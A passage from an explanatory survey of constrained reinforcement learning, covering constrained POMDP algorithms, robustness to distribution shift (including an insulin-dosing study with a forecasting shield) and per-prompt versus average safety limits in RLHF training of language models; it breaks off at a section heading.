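Other methods leave the cost limit to an outer loop and hand everything else to an ordinary POMDP solver. CGCP, which Ho and colleagues used for comparison, is the method of Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*. A linear programme looks for the best mixture of the policies found so far and supplies a multiplier for cost, and the solver uses the multiplier to look for a new policy. In the clinic with a ceiling of 0.4, this could go as follows:

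1. Start with two policies, the strong drug for everyone (reward 10, cost 0.8) and the standard treatment for everyone (reward 6, cost 0). The best mixture is half and half, with a reward of 8. An extra unit of permitted cost would be worth 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 units of reward, so the multiplier is 5.
2. Find the best policy for the reward r − 5c, without any limit. It gives the strong drug only after a negative test, for a reward of 8.96 and a cost of 0.16.
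3. Add this policy and solve the linear programme again. The best mixture now uses the new policy for 62.5% of patients and the strong drug for the rest. This is the solution from the first view, with a reward of 9.35 and a multiplier of 1.625.
4. Look for a better policy with the new multiplier. There is none, so the mixture is optimal.

The linear programme specifies the lottery, which the multiplier alone does not. Walraven and Spaan replace the exact solver with an approximate one so that the method can handle larger problems. They also calculate an upper bound on the optimal reward to show how much reward the approximation may have lost. They plan for a fixed number of steps without discounting, because a limit on discounted resource use has no clear meaning for, say, a maintenance budget.

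Their model also covers many independent agents with one shared limit, such as a set of bridges whose condition nobody can observe exactly. For bridges, spending a shared repair budget wherever it does the most good makes sense. If the agents were patients and the cost were harm, the same programme would concentrate the harm on the patients for whom it produced the most reward.

Kalagarla and colleagues also solve a series of ordinary POMDPs, but they adjust the multiplier with a method from online learning, which lets them prove how the remaining error depends on the number of rounds. They note that work on column generation discusses only eventual convergence. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) combined a learned multiplier with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by random simulation. Their planner needs only a simulator, not a table of probabilities. According to Zaccaria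 and colleagues, it converges to the right answer in the limit under additional assumptions, but has no guarantee after any finite time.

### How hard planning and learning are

Even without a cost limit, finding the best policy for a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class of problems is much larger than NP. Approximation is also hard in the worst case. Khonji, Jasour and Williams, in *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP*, cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best reward, however small, when the number of steps grows with the problem.

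An ordinary POMDP with a short, fixed number of steps is easy to solve by searching all possible records. Khonji and colleagues prove that adding a cost limit makes the problem NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic, even with two steps and a fully visible state. As with run-wise limits, this is because the problem contains the knapsack problem. Their algorithm keeps the expected cost within the limit and achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best reward, in time polynomial in 1/ε and the number of possible records. With four actions and five observations, there are about 674,000 records over five steps and about two trillion over ten.

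The algorithm may return a plan that stops early because it has used up its cost budget. Khonji and colleagues suggest treating the stop as a safe manoeuvre, such as an underwater glider floating to the surface. A patient halfway through a course of treatment may have no equivalent safe option.

A learner who doesn't know the model may also need exponentially many attempts to find a good policy, even with unlimited computing power. For example, a course of treatment might have ten steps with four options at each, where only one sequence of choices works and there is no sign of progress until the end. There are about a million possible sequences, and each attempt requires another patient.

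*RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) proves a similar result for hidden types that stay fixed during an episode. The number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of types, but efficient learning is possible if the learner finds out each person's type afterwards. For example, a clinic could run a genetic test after treatment to find out whether each patient was sensitive, although the result would come too late to protect that patient. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for types whose behaviour differs clearly enough, under further technical assumptions.

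### Remembering only the recent past

Zaccaria and colleagues avoid the worst case by assuming that the distant past doesn't matter much. They keep only the last l actions and l + 1 observations and treat each possible window of this kind as a visible state, which turns the constrained POMDP into a CMDP with finitely many states. They compute a belief for each window by applying Bayes' rule as if nothing had happened before the window began.

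This belief may be wrong, because earlier observations could have changed it. Filter stability is the assumption that such influence fades at a steady rate. Let b(h) be the belief after history h, and b(h, a, o) the belief after one more action a and observation o. The assumption is that, for some κ between 0 and 1,

‖b(h, a, o) − b(h′, a, o)‖ ≤ (1 − κ) ‖b(h) − b(h′)‖

for every pair of histories h and h′, every action and every observation. The distance is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, so it is never more than 1. Two people who start with different beliefs and then see the same l steps will therefore disagree by at most (1 − κ)^l.

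If rewards and costs are between 0 and 1 at each step, an error of this size in the belief changes the expected reward or cost of one step by at most 2(1 − κ)^l. It also distorts the probabilities of the next observation, and therefore the estimated value of everything that follows. Adding both effects over all future steps gives the bound on the error in a policy's total reward or cost:

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l ÷ (1 − γ)²

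A policy that meets the limit d in the window model could thus exceed it by up to δ(l) in the real problem. To prevent this, Zaccaria and colleagues tighten the limit in the window model to d − δ(l). If some policy in the real problem stays below d by more than 2δ(l), the tightened problem still has a strictly safe solution.

### The algorithm and its theorem

Let d′ be the limit in the window model, tightened or not, and let ξ′ be the remaining safety margin there. The algorithm runs for K rounds:

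1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions in every window and a multiplier λ of 0.
2. Estimate the current policy's expected cost V_c, and for every window and action estimate Q, the expected total of r − λc if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η₁Q), where η₁ is a step size, and rescale the probabilities in each window so that they add up to 1.
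4. Replace λ with λ + η₂(V_c − d′), cut off at 0 and at 2 ÷ ((1 − γ)ξ′).
5. Return to step 2.

The theorem bounds how far the K policies, on average, fall short of the best possible reward and exceed the true limit d. There are three sources of error: the window, the estimates in step 2 and the finite number of rounds. The last of these shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. More rounds and better estimates don't reduce the window error, but a longer window does. For the cost limit, the bound has the form

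average violation ≤ O( max(0, d′ − d + δ(l)) + estimation error + √(log |A| ÷ K) )

where |A| is the number of actions and O hides constant factors. With the tightened limit, the first term is zero. Zaccaria and colleagues describe this as the first result for constrained POMDPs with an unknown model that bounds both the lost reward and the violation after a finite number of rounds.

But the violation is averaged over rounds, which allows the same offsets as the clinic's training loop under the first view. Zaccaria and colleagues state that the theorem guarantees neither the safety of each round nor the quality of the final policy. Within each round, the limit still applies only to an average. In the clinic, even if a window held a patient's whole record and so removed the window error entirely, the algorithm could still give every sensitive patient the strong drug.

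### What a window costs

Suppose κ = 0.5, so that disagreement at least halves at each step, and γ = 0.9. Then δ(l) = 200 × 0.5^l, and an error below 0.1 requires l = 11. With five observations and four actions, the number of full windows is 5¹² × 4¹¹, or about 10¹⁵. The algorithm stores and updates a probability for every action in each window.

Even this window gives a weak guarantee on reward. If the safest policy stays 0.5 below the limit, the bound on the reward lost by planning with windows and a tightened limit is about 6.5, and no policy could earn more than 10 in total. With l = 15, the bound falls to about 0.26, but there are then about 10²⁰ windows. With the theorem's constants, it also takes about 13 million rounds for the part of the violation bound that depends on K to fall below 0.1.

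When the estimates come from experience, Step 2 also requires the agent to keep visiting every relevant window and trying every action in it. The algorithm doesn't ensure this by itself, so Zaccaria and colleagues assume it when they calculate how much experience is enough. In a hospital, trying every action would include the harmful ones.

These are worst-case figures, and short windows did better in the experiments. An agent had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal while limiting its discounted number of visits to unsafe cells to about 0.692. It could not see its position, only one of five noisy signals such as "edge" or "near-hazard". The table compares policies that Zaccaria and colleagues computed directly from the known model with the output of their algorithm after 10,000 rounds:

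| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known model, visible position | 4.162 | 0.692 |
| Known model, hidden position | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Known model, hidden position, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Algorithm, l = 0 | 1.599 | 1.374 |
| Algorithm, l = 2 | 2.750 | 1.023 |
| Algorithm, l = 4 | 3.329 | 0.929 |

Hiding the position cuts the best achievable reward under the limit by 18%. The best policy with full memory earns a reward of approximately 3.426, and the algorithm came within 3% of that with l = 4 and 800,000 full windows. However, its cost was 34% over the limit. Zaccaria and colleagues had not tightened the limit in these runs because they didn't know κ. In separate runs with l = 3, tighter limits lowered both the cost and the reward.

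The algorithm's figures are averages over all 10,000 rounds, so they do not measure how safe the final policy was. The runs also used exact calculations in step 2 instead of estimates from experience. When Zaccaria and colleagues switched to estimates, both reward and safety generally got worse.

### A type that never fades

Filter stability is plausible for the grid, where the agent keeps moving and an old signal reveals little about its current position. In the clinic, however, a patient's type doesn't change. Suppose the belief that a patient is sensitive is 0.1 for one patient and 0.027 for another, who has already had a negative test. If both then get the standard treatment, which reveals nothing about type, neither belief changes. The difference between them doesn't shrink, so the condition would need κ = 0, which the assumption excludes.

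An informative observation can move the beliefs further apart. If both patients now test positive, the beliefs rise to 0.31 and 0.1, and the difference grows from 0.07 to 0.21. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of being sensitive by the same factor for both patients, so one patient's odds remain four times the other's however many results they share. Zaccaria and colleagues mention a weaker version of the assumption, in which beliefs need to converge only over several steps. It fails too, because the doctor could give the standard treatment any number of times in a row.

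The window is dangerous in practice because harmful reactions eventually drop out of it. Suppose a patient is treated every month and one month reacts badly to the strong drug. The doctor now knows she is sensitive and switches to the standard treatment. With l = 11, the reaction drops out after 12 more treatments. In the window model, the belief that she is sensitive then returns to 0.1 and the expected cost of the strong drug to 0.8, when it is really 8. The doctor could give her the drug again, and then once every 13 treatments for as long as she remains a patient. A longer window would make this less frequent but would not prevent it.

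Separate limits for each type don't solve the problem because, as the first view showed, such a limit weights each cost by the belief that the patient is of that type, divided by how common the type is. If the window has reset the belief that a patient is sensitive from 1 to 0.1, the model underestimates the harm to sensitive patients by a factor of ten.

Windows can still work for fixed types if each step brings fresh evidence. If the clinic repeated its test every month with independent errors, the majority of the last 11 results would be right about 99% of the time, and forgetting older results would hardly matter. But if only the strong drug revealed the type, getting fresh evidence would mean harming sensitive patients repeatedly. The better remedy is to keep the important facts permanently visible, as hospitals do when they note a drug allergy at the top of a patient's file. This requires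 the designer to know in advance which facts about a person will still matter years later.

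## Whether a guarantee survives new people and changed conditions

A hospital develops a treatment policy on one group of patients and then uses it on others, who may differ. Such a difference is called distribution shift. Whether a guarantee still holds for the new group depends on what the guarantee limits and what has changed.

### A new mix of patients or a worse test

Suppose the clinic moves to a town where 20% of patients are sensitive instead of 10%. The policy chosen under the average limit gives everyone the strong drug, so its mean cost rises from 0.8 to 1.6, above the ceiling of 1. The type-wise policy gives the strong drug to 62.5% of the patients who test negative. A sensitive patient still tests negative with probability 0.2, so her expected cost remains 0.2 × 0.625 × 8 = 1, however many other patients are sensitive.

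Now suppose that 10% of patients are sensitive, as before, but a new batch of tests catches only half of them. The type-wise policy then gives a sensitive patient an expected cost of 2.5. The policy designed for the average limit still meets it, because that policy doesn't use the test.

The table shows what happens to each limit if the doctor doesn't notice the change and keeps the old policy. Under the old policy for the cap on the harm rate, the doctor gives the strong drug after every negative test and after 37.5% of positive ones.

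| Limit | Quantity it limits | Ceiling | Before | Share of sensitive patients doubles | Test misses half of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | mean cost | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| History-wise | expected cost after a negative test | 1 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Type-wise | expected cost to a sensitive patient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Run-wise | highest possible cost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap on harm rate | share of patients harmed | 5% | 5% | 10% | 6.9% |

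The history-wise policy stays within its limit both times only because it started below it. It would exceed the limit if more than 36% of patients were sensitive. The type-wise policy is already at its limit, so any drop in the detection rate would push it over. Even the run-wise limit would fail if some of the new patients were allergic to the standard treatment.

A clinic can prepare for a new mix of patient types by leaving a margin below the limit on mean cost. If no type becomes more than R times as common, the mean cost can rise at most R-fold. To prepare for a doubling, the doctor would plan for a mean cost of 0.5, which lowers the mean reward from 10 to 9.51. To prepare for any mix, the doctor would have to allow for a town where everyone is sensitive. A type-wise limit is therefore equivalent to an average limit that holds for every mix of the listed types.

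This margin doesn't help when the new patients react differently from every listed type. Experiments are needed to measure how much worse a policy performs in that case.

### Trained on one patient, tested on nine

Diabetes is a good test case because people differ a lot in how strongly insulin lowers their blood glucose, and a controller can't observe this trait directly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) simulated nine cohorts of ten patients, one for each combination of age group (children, adolescents or adults) and condition (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, or type 2 without a pump).

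Every five minutes, the learner receives a noisy glucose reading, recent insulin and meals, and the time of day, and it recommends an insulin dose and a meal. Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe-learning algorithms, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on a single patient from each cohort. All eight use a limit on expected cost, where the cost reflects dangerous glucose levels. The policies then treated the other nine patients for seven simulated days without further training.

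The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points a shield added to time in range for each condition.

| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.28 | 76.73 | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 |
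| CUP | 89.36 | 77.70 | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 |
| FOCOPS | 88.08 | 75.42 | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 |
| CRPO | 84.94 | 74.50 | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.29 | 75.20 | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 |
| RCPO | 82.98 | 74.09 | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.79 | 74.43 | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 |
| PCPO | 36.74 | 38.75 | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 |

Without the shield, time in range fell by about 8 to 13 percentage points for seven of the algorithms. All seven were above 80% on the training patient and below 80% on the others. An index of clinical risk, which rises with both low and high glucose, increased from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, never learned to control glucose. Both sets of results come from seven-day runs, so the drop is due to the new patients, not the longer period.

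The study makes the shift large on purpose. Training on one patient doesn't reward a policy for learning to treat anyone else, and the study doesn't test whether training on five or fifty patients would have closed the gap. It shows that a limit met for one person doesn't transfer to the next. A failure on new members of a population that the policy had trained on would be a stronger finding. The paper also reports clinical measures rather than the cost that the algorithms had to limit. Its figures are averages, so they don't show whether all nine patients lost about ten points or a few lost far more.

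### A shield that forecasts each patient's glucose

The shields in the third view relied on a model of what can happen after each action. Nobody has such a model for a new patient, so Kwon and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast glucose up to two hours ahead. The network learns a set of typical glucose curves. For each patient, it finds the weighted combination that best fits her recent record and uses the same weights to forecast her glucose. This lets it infer her hidden type from her history without naming it.

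At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, favour a rescue meal and penalise any insulin.
2. If it is between 60 and 80, don't use the forecast, because small errors near the boundary made the shield overreact.
3. If it is 80 or above, take the insulin doses that the policy is most likely to choose, pair each with every meal size, and forecast the result.
4. Penalise a pair if the forecast drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold, which is somewhat below 180.

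A further rule discourages large insulin doses while glucose is in the normal range.

The theorem behind the shield concerns forecasts that are too high, since these hide a coming drop in glucose. Kwon and colleagues call a predictor (ε, α)-reliable if, for any action,

P(the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε) ≥ 1 − α

If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above 70 + ε, true glucose stays at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. This is because, with at least that probability, the forecast is never more than ε too high. A threshold of 80 corresponds to ε = 10.

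The proof limits how often an action is both permitted and harmful, not the share of permitted actions that are harmful. The guarantee also covers only a single forecast period of at most two hours, and a week has 84 two-hour periods.

The larger problem is whether the predictor is reliable for new patients. In the main accuracy test, its root-mean-square error was 4.42 mg/dL, and Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10, roughly twice that. But in a separate test on unseen patients, the mean absolute error was 12.8 for adults with type 1 diabetes, 16.3 for adolescents and 30.0 for children. This error exceeded 10 in five of the nine cohorts. These figures include forecasts that were too low as well as too high, so they don't give α directly, but with an average error of three times the margin, the theorem probably gives children with type 1 diabetes very little protection. Fitting the weights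 to each patient instead of using average weights reduced the error by only 1–10%.

The shield also makes penalised actions less likely rather than blocking them. It multiplies their probability by e⁻⁵, e⁻¹⁰ or e⁻¹⁵, depending on the algorithm, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If a policy gave 90% probability to an unsafe dose, the mildest penalty would reduce that to about 6%. The shield runs forecasts only for the policy's most likely doses, and the unchecked doses gain probability whenever it penalises the likely ones.

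### What the shield gained and where it failed

Despite these gaps in the theory, the shield helped most of the policies. The largest gains were for type 2 patients with a pump. PPO-Lagrangian improved by 14 points to 92.95% in this group, and CPO improved by almost as much, to 95.05%. For type 1 patients, the shield reduced CPO's rate of low glucose from 12.4% to 5.5% without causing more high glucose.

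Kwon and colleagues compared the forecast-based shield with one made of fixed rules, similar to the automatic shut-off in some insulin pumps. The fixed rules cut CPO's rate of low glucose further, to 1.8%, but raised its rate of high glucose from 0.3% to 7.1%. With PPO-Lagrangian, high glucose rose from 2.0% to 14.2%, and time in range fell by more than five percentage points. A hospital that limited only low glucose would prefer the fixed rules, while one that limited overall risk would prefer the forecasts.

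The forecasting shield depends on the policy behind it, because it can only shift probability among the actions the policy proposes. It did almost nothing for PCPO and for CUP with type 1 patients. For type 2 patients without a pump, time in range rose by 0.7 to 4.5 points with three algorithms, but glucose also swung more widely. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly. They also warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

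All these gains are averages over the three age groups, so they don't show whether the shield helped the children for whom its forecasts were worst.

### Limits that hold for a whole set of models

A planner can also prepare for differences between people before meeting them. Instead of a single transition model T, the planner specifies an uncertainty set 𝒫 of models. A robust constraint requires the cost limit to hold for all of them, and the planner usually maximises the worst-case reward as well:

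maximise min_{T in 𝒫} V_r(π, T), subject to V_c(π, T) ≤ d for every T in 𝒫

The set usually contains every model that is close enough to an estimated model T₀. Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs*, use three definitions of closeness, each with a radius R:

- **Contamination.** With probability R, something arbitrary happens instead of what T₀ predicts.
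- **Total variation.** Up to a share R of the probability can move from some outcomes to others.
- **Wasserstein distance.** This also counts how far the probability moves, so a shift to a similar outcome uses up less of the radius than a shift to a very different one.

Suppose R is 0.05 and the clinic estimates that the strong drug causes a side effect in 10% of patients, with a cost of 8 for each patient affected. In the contamination set, the highest probability of the side effect is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 14.5%, so the worst-case cost is 1.16. In the total variation set, the highest probability is 15%, so the worst-case cost is 1.2. Both costs are above the ceiling of 1, so giving everyone the drug violates the robust limit, although it meets the ordinary average limit.

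Sets of this size allow for errors in the clinic's average but not for differences between its patients. The probability of the side effect is 100% for a sensitive patient and 0% for a tolerant one. A total variation set centred on 10% must have a radius of 0.9 to include both. The worst-case cost of the drug is then 8, and without a test the doctor can give it to only one patient in eight, as under the type-wise limit.

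With a set this wide, a robust constraint does protect individuals. Let T_i be the transition model that describes person i. If T_i is in 𝒫, then from a given starting state

V_c(π, T_i) ≤ max_{T in 𝒫} V_c(π, T) ≤ d

so this person's expected cost is within the ceiling, whatever the mix of people around her. The research on robust constraints treats 𝒫 as uncertainty about one environment. To apply it to each member of a population is an inference from the definition, not a theorem from that research.

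Ma and colleagues limit the average harm across starting states, so harm to patients who arrive severely ill could exceed the limit unless the planner sets a separate one for each starting state.

The other condition is that the set contains the person. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) includes a related result as an exercise. If a set built from data contains the true model with probability 95%, the policy achieves at least its worst-case value with at least that probability. By the same reasoning, a set that contains 95% of people protects at least 95% of them, but the 5% outside it could all belong to one hidden type.

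Wider sets also lower the reward. Suppose the doctor knows only that the test catches between 50% and 90% of sensitive patients. To keep a sensitive patient's expected cost within 1 in the worst case, the doctor can give the strong drug after only 25% of negative tests, instead of 62.5%. If the test still catches 80%, the mean reward is 6.74 instead of 7.85.

### Why the multiplier can fail

Robust constraints are also harder to solve, because the multiplier from the first view may not lead to the best policy. Ma and colleagues prove this with a two-state problem, which can be pictured as one about a machine that earns 1 per step while it works and nothing during a service, after which it always goes back to work. At each working step, the operator can call for a service, which then starts with some fixed but unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5, and the machine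 must get a minimum discounted amount of service whatever that probability is.

Ma and colleagues set this minimum at 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. With a minimum of 0.1, their formulas do show a gap. If the operator calls with probability x at each working step, the guaranteed values are:

- reward: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1875x)
- amount of service: 0.125x ÷ (0.5 + 0.0625x)

The reward is lowest when calls often succeed, and the service is lowest when they rarely do. To guarantee a service of 0.1, the operator needs x ≈ 0.42, which guarantees a reward of 1.727. The dual problem gives 1.755. At its multiplier of about 2.45, never calling and always calling both maximise the Lagrangian. The first provides no service, and the second provides more than twice the required amount.

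In an ordinary CMDP, every lottery between these two has a matching policy that randomises at each step. But that policy depends on the transition probabilities, which the operator doesn't know here. Satheesh and colleagues explain the failure similarly: the occupancy measures that policies can achieve under the worst-case models need not form a convex set, so the proof from the first view fails.

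In this example, a single lottery before the start closes the duality gap. With probability 0.45 the operator commits to always calling, and otherwise to never calling. The guaranteed reward is then 1.755 and the guaranteed mean amount of service is 0.1. But the lottery spreads the service unequally, because 55% of machines would never get any. Ma and colleagues mention that other researchers have proved strong duality for a different class of policies.

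### RRPO

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, does without a multiplier. It builds on CRPO, one of the eight algorithms in the diabetes study, which improves the reward while all limits hold and otherwise works on a limit that the policy has broken. Near a limit, CRPO tends to swing back and forth, so RRPO also keeps a record of the best acceptable policy. In each round, it does the following:

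1. Estimate the current policy's worst-case reward and worst-case costs.
2. If a cost is over its limit by more than a tolerance δ, change the policy to reduce that cost.
3. If all costs are acceptable but the reward is more than δ below the recorded target, change the policy to raise the reward.
4. If the costs and the reward are all acceptable, save the policy and make its reward the new target.

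As printed, the last step doesn't change the policy, so a working version would also have to keep improving the reward there.

The convergence theorem assumes accurate estimates, and it also assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state even under its worst-case model. After K rounds, both the lost reward and the excess over the limit are then at most of the order

1/√K + c

where c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest total variation distance between two of its models for any state and action. More rounds shrink the first term but not the second. Ma and colleagues added c after a public review uncovered an error in an earlier proof. For small estimation errors, c may be negligible. But a set that contains both sensitive and tolerant patients has c = 1, the largest possible value, so the theorem guarantees little in the case where the set would protect individuals.

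Satheesh and colleagues list other methods that avoid the multiplier and reach any desired accuracy with enough data. They add one for long-run average costs. Each of its steps targets the largest violation, or the main objective if no limit is at risk. The number of samples it needs for an error of ε grows as 1/ε⁴ if some policy meets all limits with room to spare, and as 1/ε⁶ otherwise. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many samples in the first case and 64 times as many in the second.

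Ma and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid with obstacles. Every move worked during training, but the floor was slippery in the test. CRPO learned the shortest route, which runs close to the obstacles, while RRPO took a longer one that was safe even on a slippery floor, though each extra step lowered the reward by 0.1. In a second problem, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, and gravity was 20% stronger in the test. RRPO broke the speed limit much less than CRPO did. In a third, a simulated running robot had an energy limit. A robust method without the limit scored highest but used too much energy, and RRPO did better than a robust method with a multiplier. All three tests changed the environment as a whole, so none measured how harm falls on different individuals.

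### A worst case that fits nobody

Most fast methods for robust problems assume that the uncertainty set is rectangular, which Grand-Clément defines as letting the transitions out of each state vary independently of those out of every other state. Without some such assumption, even computing the worst-case value of a given policy can be NP-hard.

This assumption adds people who don't exist. Suppose a treatment has two stages, and the first drug causes one unit of harm to people of type A, while the second causes one unit to people of type B. Nobody belongs to both types. If the limit on each person's harm is d = 1 and there is no discounting, everyone can have both drugs. But a rectangular set that includes A and B must also include a person harmed by both drugs, for a total of 2. The planner then has to withhold one of the drugs from at least some people, even though no real patient would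 exceed the limit.

Rectangular sets can also remove the benefit of learning about a person. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but the planner doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time. A policy with memory chooses at random once, then uses the result to make the right choice from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, it guarantees a reward of 4.29, compared with 2.37 without memory.

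The advantage disappears if the right action can change from one visit to the next, because past visits then don't help predict it. It also disappears if the set includes all mixtures of the two models, because under one of these mixtures every outcome is a coin toss. Grand-Clément shows that memory never improves the worst case when a rectangular set includes all such mixtures.

This is unnecessarily pessimistic for a person with a fixed trait. A trial dose would show whether a patient is sensitive, but a planner using such a set has to treat the result as irrelevant to the next dose. The cost limit still holds for everyone in the set, but the policy achieves less reward with no benefit to any real patient. The pessimism makes more sense for traits that change, such as insulin sensitivity, which varies over the day.

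### Reweighting old records

If the clinic knows how its new patients differ from the old ones, it doesn't need to prepare for the worst case. It can reuse its old records and give more weight to the patients who resemble the new ones. The weight for someone with features x is

w(x) = P_new(x) ÷ P_old(x)

and the estimated mean cost in the new population is the average of w(x) times the recorded cost. This works under covariate shift, where the distribution of features changes but people with the same features still have the same distribution of outcomes.

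For example, suppose 10% of the old patients were over 70, compared with 50% of the new ones. The strong drug has a mean cost of 3.5 for patients over 70 and 0.5 for the rest. Each older patient in the records gets a weight of 5, and each younger one about 0.56. The estimated mean cost rises from 0.8 to 2, so the doctor learns before treating anyone that the old policy would break the limit. The estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on the few older patients in the records. With these weights, 1,000 records give about as much precision as 360 records from the new population.

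The guarantee in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* assumes that new people come from the same population as the trial. The paper notes that the method extends to covariate shift. The p-value then uses the sum of people's weights instead of the number of people. If a group is 50 times as common in the new population as in the trial, each member has a weight of 50. With a cap of 2.5% on the harm rate, the method needs about 1,950 people for calibration, instead of 39, before it can treat anyone in that group.

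The weights have to be correct, and the old records must include every kind of person who might appear in the new population. If a trial had no patients over 70, for example, no weighting could make up for their absence. The features also have to capture whatever has changed, which they don't do when the change is in a hidden type.

In the town where the share of sensitive patients has doubled, 32% of patients test positive instead of 26%. If the doctor reweights the old records by test result, the estimated mean cost of giving everyone the strong drug is 0.93, which is under the ceiling, but the true mean is 1.6. The weights correct for the larger number of positive tests, but patients with the same result are now more likely to be sensitive. For example, the probability that a patient who tests negative is sensitive has risen from 2.7% to 5.9%.

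The doctor could reweight by type instead. In old records of patients who took the strong drug, the side effects show who was sensitive. If the test is as accurate as before, the new share p of sensitive patients must satisfy 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.32, so p = 20%. Sensitive patients in the records then get a weight of 2, and the estimate is correct. But the same 32% would result if only 10% of patients were sensitive and the test now wrongly flagged 27% of tolerant patients instead of 20%. The mean cost would then still be 0.8. The doctor can't distinguish the two cases from test results alone and would have to find out the true type of some new patients.

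## Language models: one safety limit for all prompts or one for each

Developers training a chatbot to be helpful without being harmful have to choose among the same kinds of limit as the clinic. Prompts, the questions or requests users type, correspond to patients, and harmful answers to side effects.

### From human preferences to a cost limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer y to y′ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(x, y′) − R(x, y))). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for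 moving far from its starting point.

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately instead of combining them in a single score. They trained a cost model C(x, y) alongside the reward model. Annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned from both these labels and comparisons between responses, so it tends to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

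Dai and colleagues first state the goal as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response, a run-wise limit. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, they instead limit the mean cost over all prompts and responses, using a learned multiplier as in the first view. Human evaluators found Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training.

### How one answer pays for another

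Suppose users ask a chatbot how to store medicines as often as they ask it how to break into a parked car. Its answer about medicines has a cost of −10, and its answer about the car, which includes instructions, has a cost of 5. The mean cost is −2.5, so the chatbot meets a limit of zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the same two costs in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* to illustrate what they call safety compensation.

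Negative costs make this worse than in the clinic, where no patient's cost could be below zero. If nine prompts in ten have answers with a cost of −10, the answers to the tenth can have a mean cost of 90 without breaking the limit. Even when the chatbot is over the limit, making the medicine answer 5 units safer counts as much as making the car answer harmless.

Peng and colleagues chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF didn't make it any safer.

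### Counting only the positive part

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with its positive part, {C}⁺ = max(C, 0). The two answers then count as 0 and 5, with a mean of 2.5, and no answer can offset another. The new condition is

E[ {C(x, y)}⁺ ] = 0

An average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, apart from cases with a total probability of zero. The condition therefore requires practically every response to every prompt in the distribution to be under the limit.

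A small positive mean cost guarantees much less than a mean of zero. If the mean is 0.05, one response in 100 could have a cost of 5, or one in 1,000 a cost of 50. Those responses could all be answers to the same rare question, just as a limit on the average lets a rare type of patient bear a high cost. A standard language model gives every possible response some probability, so its mean cost can approach zero but can't reach it if any possible response is harmful.

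The positive part also rules out the usual theory of multipliers. Since its mean can't be negative, no policy can meet the limit with room to spare, so Slater's condition fails. RePO therefore uses a penalty weight λ that never falls:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, generate a response to each, and compute its reward and cost.
2. Divide the responses into safe ones, with C ≤ 0, and unsafe ones.
3. For safe responses, aim only for a higher reward. For unsafe ones, aim for a higher value of reward minus λ times cost, divided by 1 + λ to keep the two groups on the same scale.
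4. Update the language model with both groups together, limiting the size of the change as in PPO.
5. Raise λ in proportion to the batch's mean positive part, up to a fixed maximum.
6. Update the networks that estimate future reward and cost, and return to step 1.

Peng and colleagues prove that the strict problem is equivalent to one with this penalty, provided that λ can grow without limit. The algorithm, however, caps λ at 15 for one model and 80 for another. It would depart from the proof even without the cap, because the division in step 3 keeps the weight on an unsafe response's cost bounded however large λ gets. If unsafe responses are rare enough, the combined push toward higher reward from the safe responses can outweigh the penalty on the unsafe ones.

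### How well RePO worked

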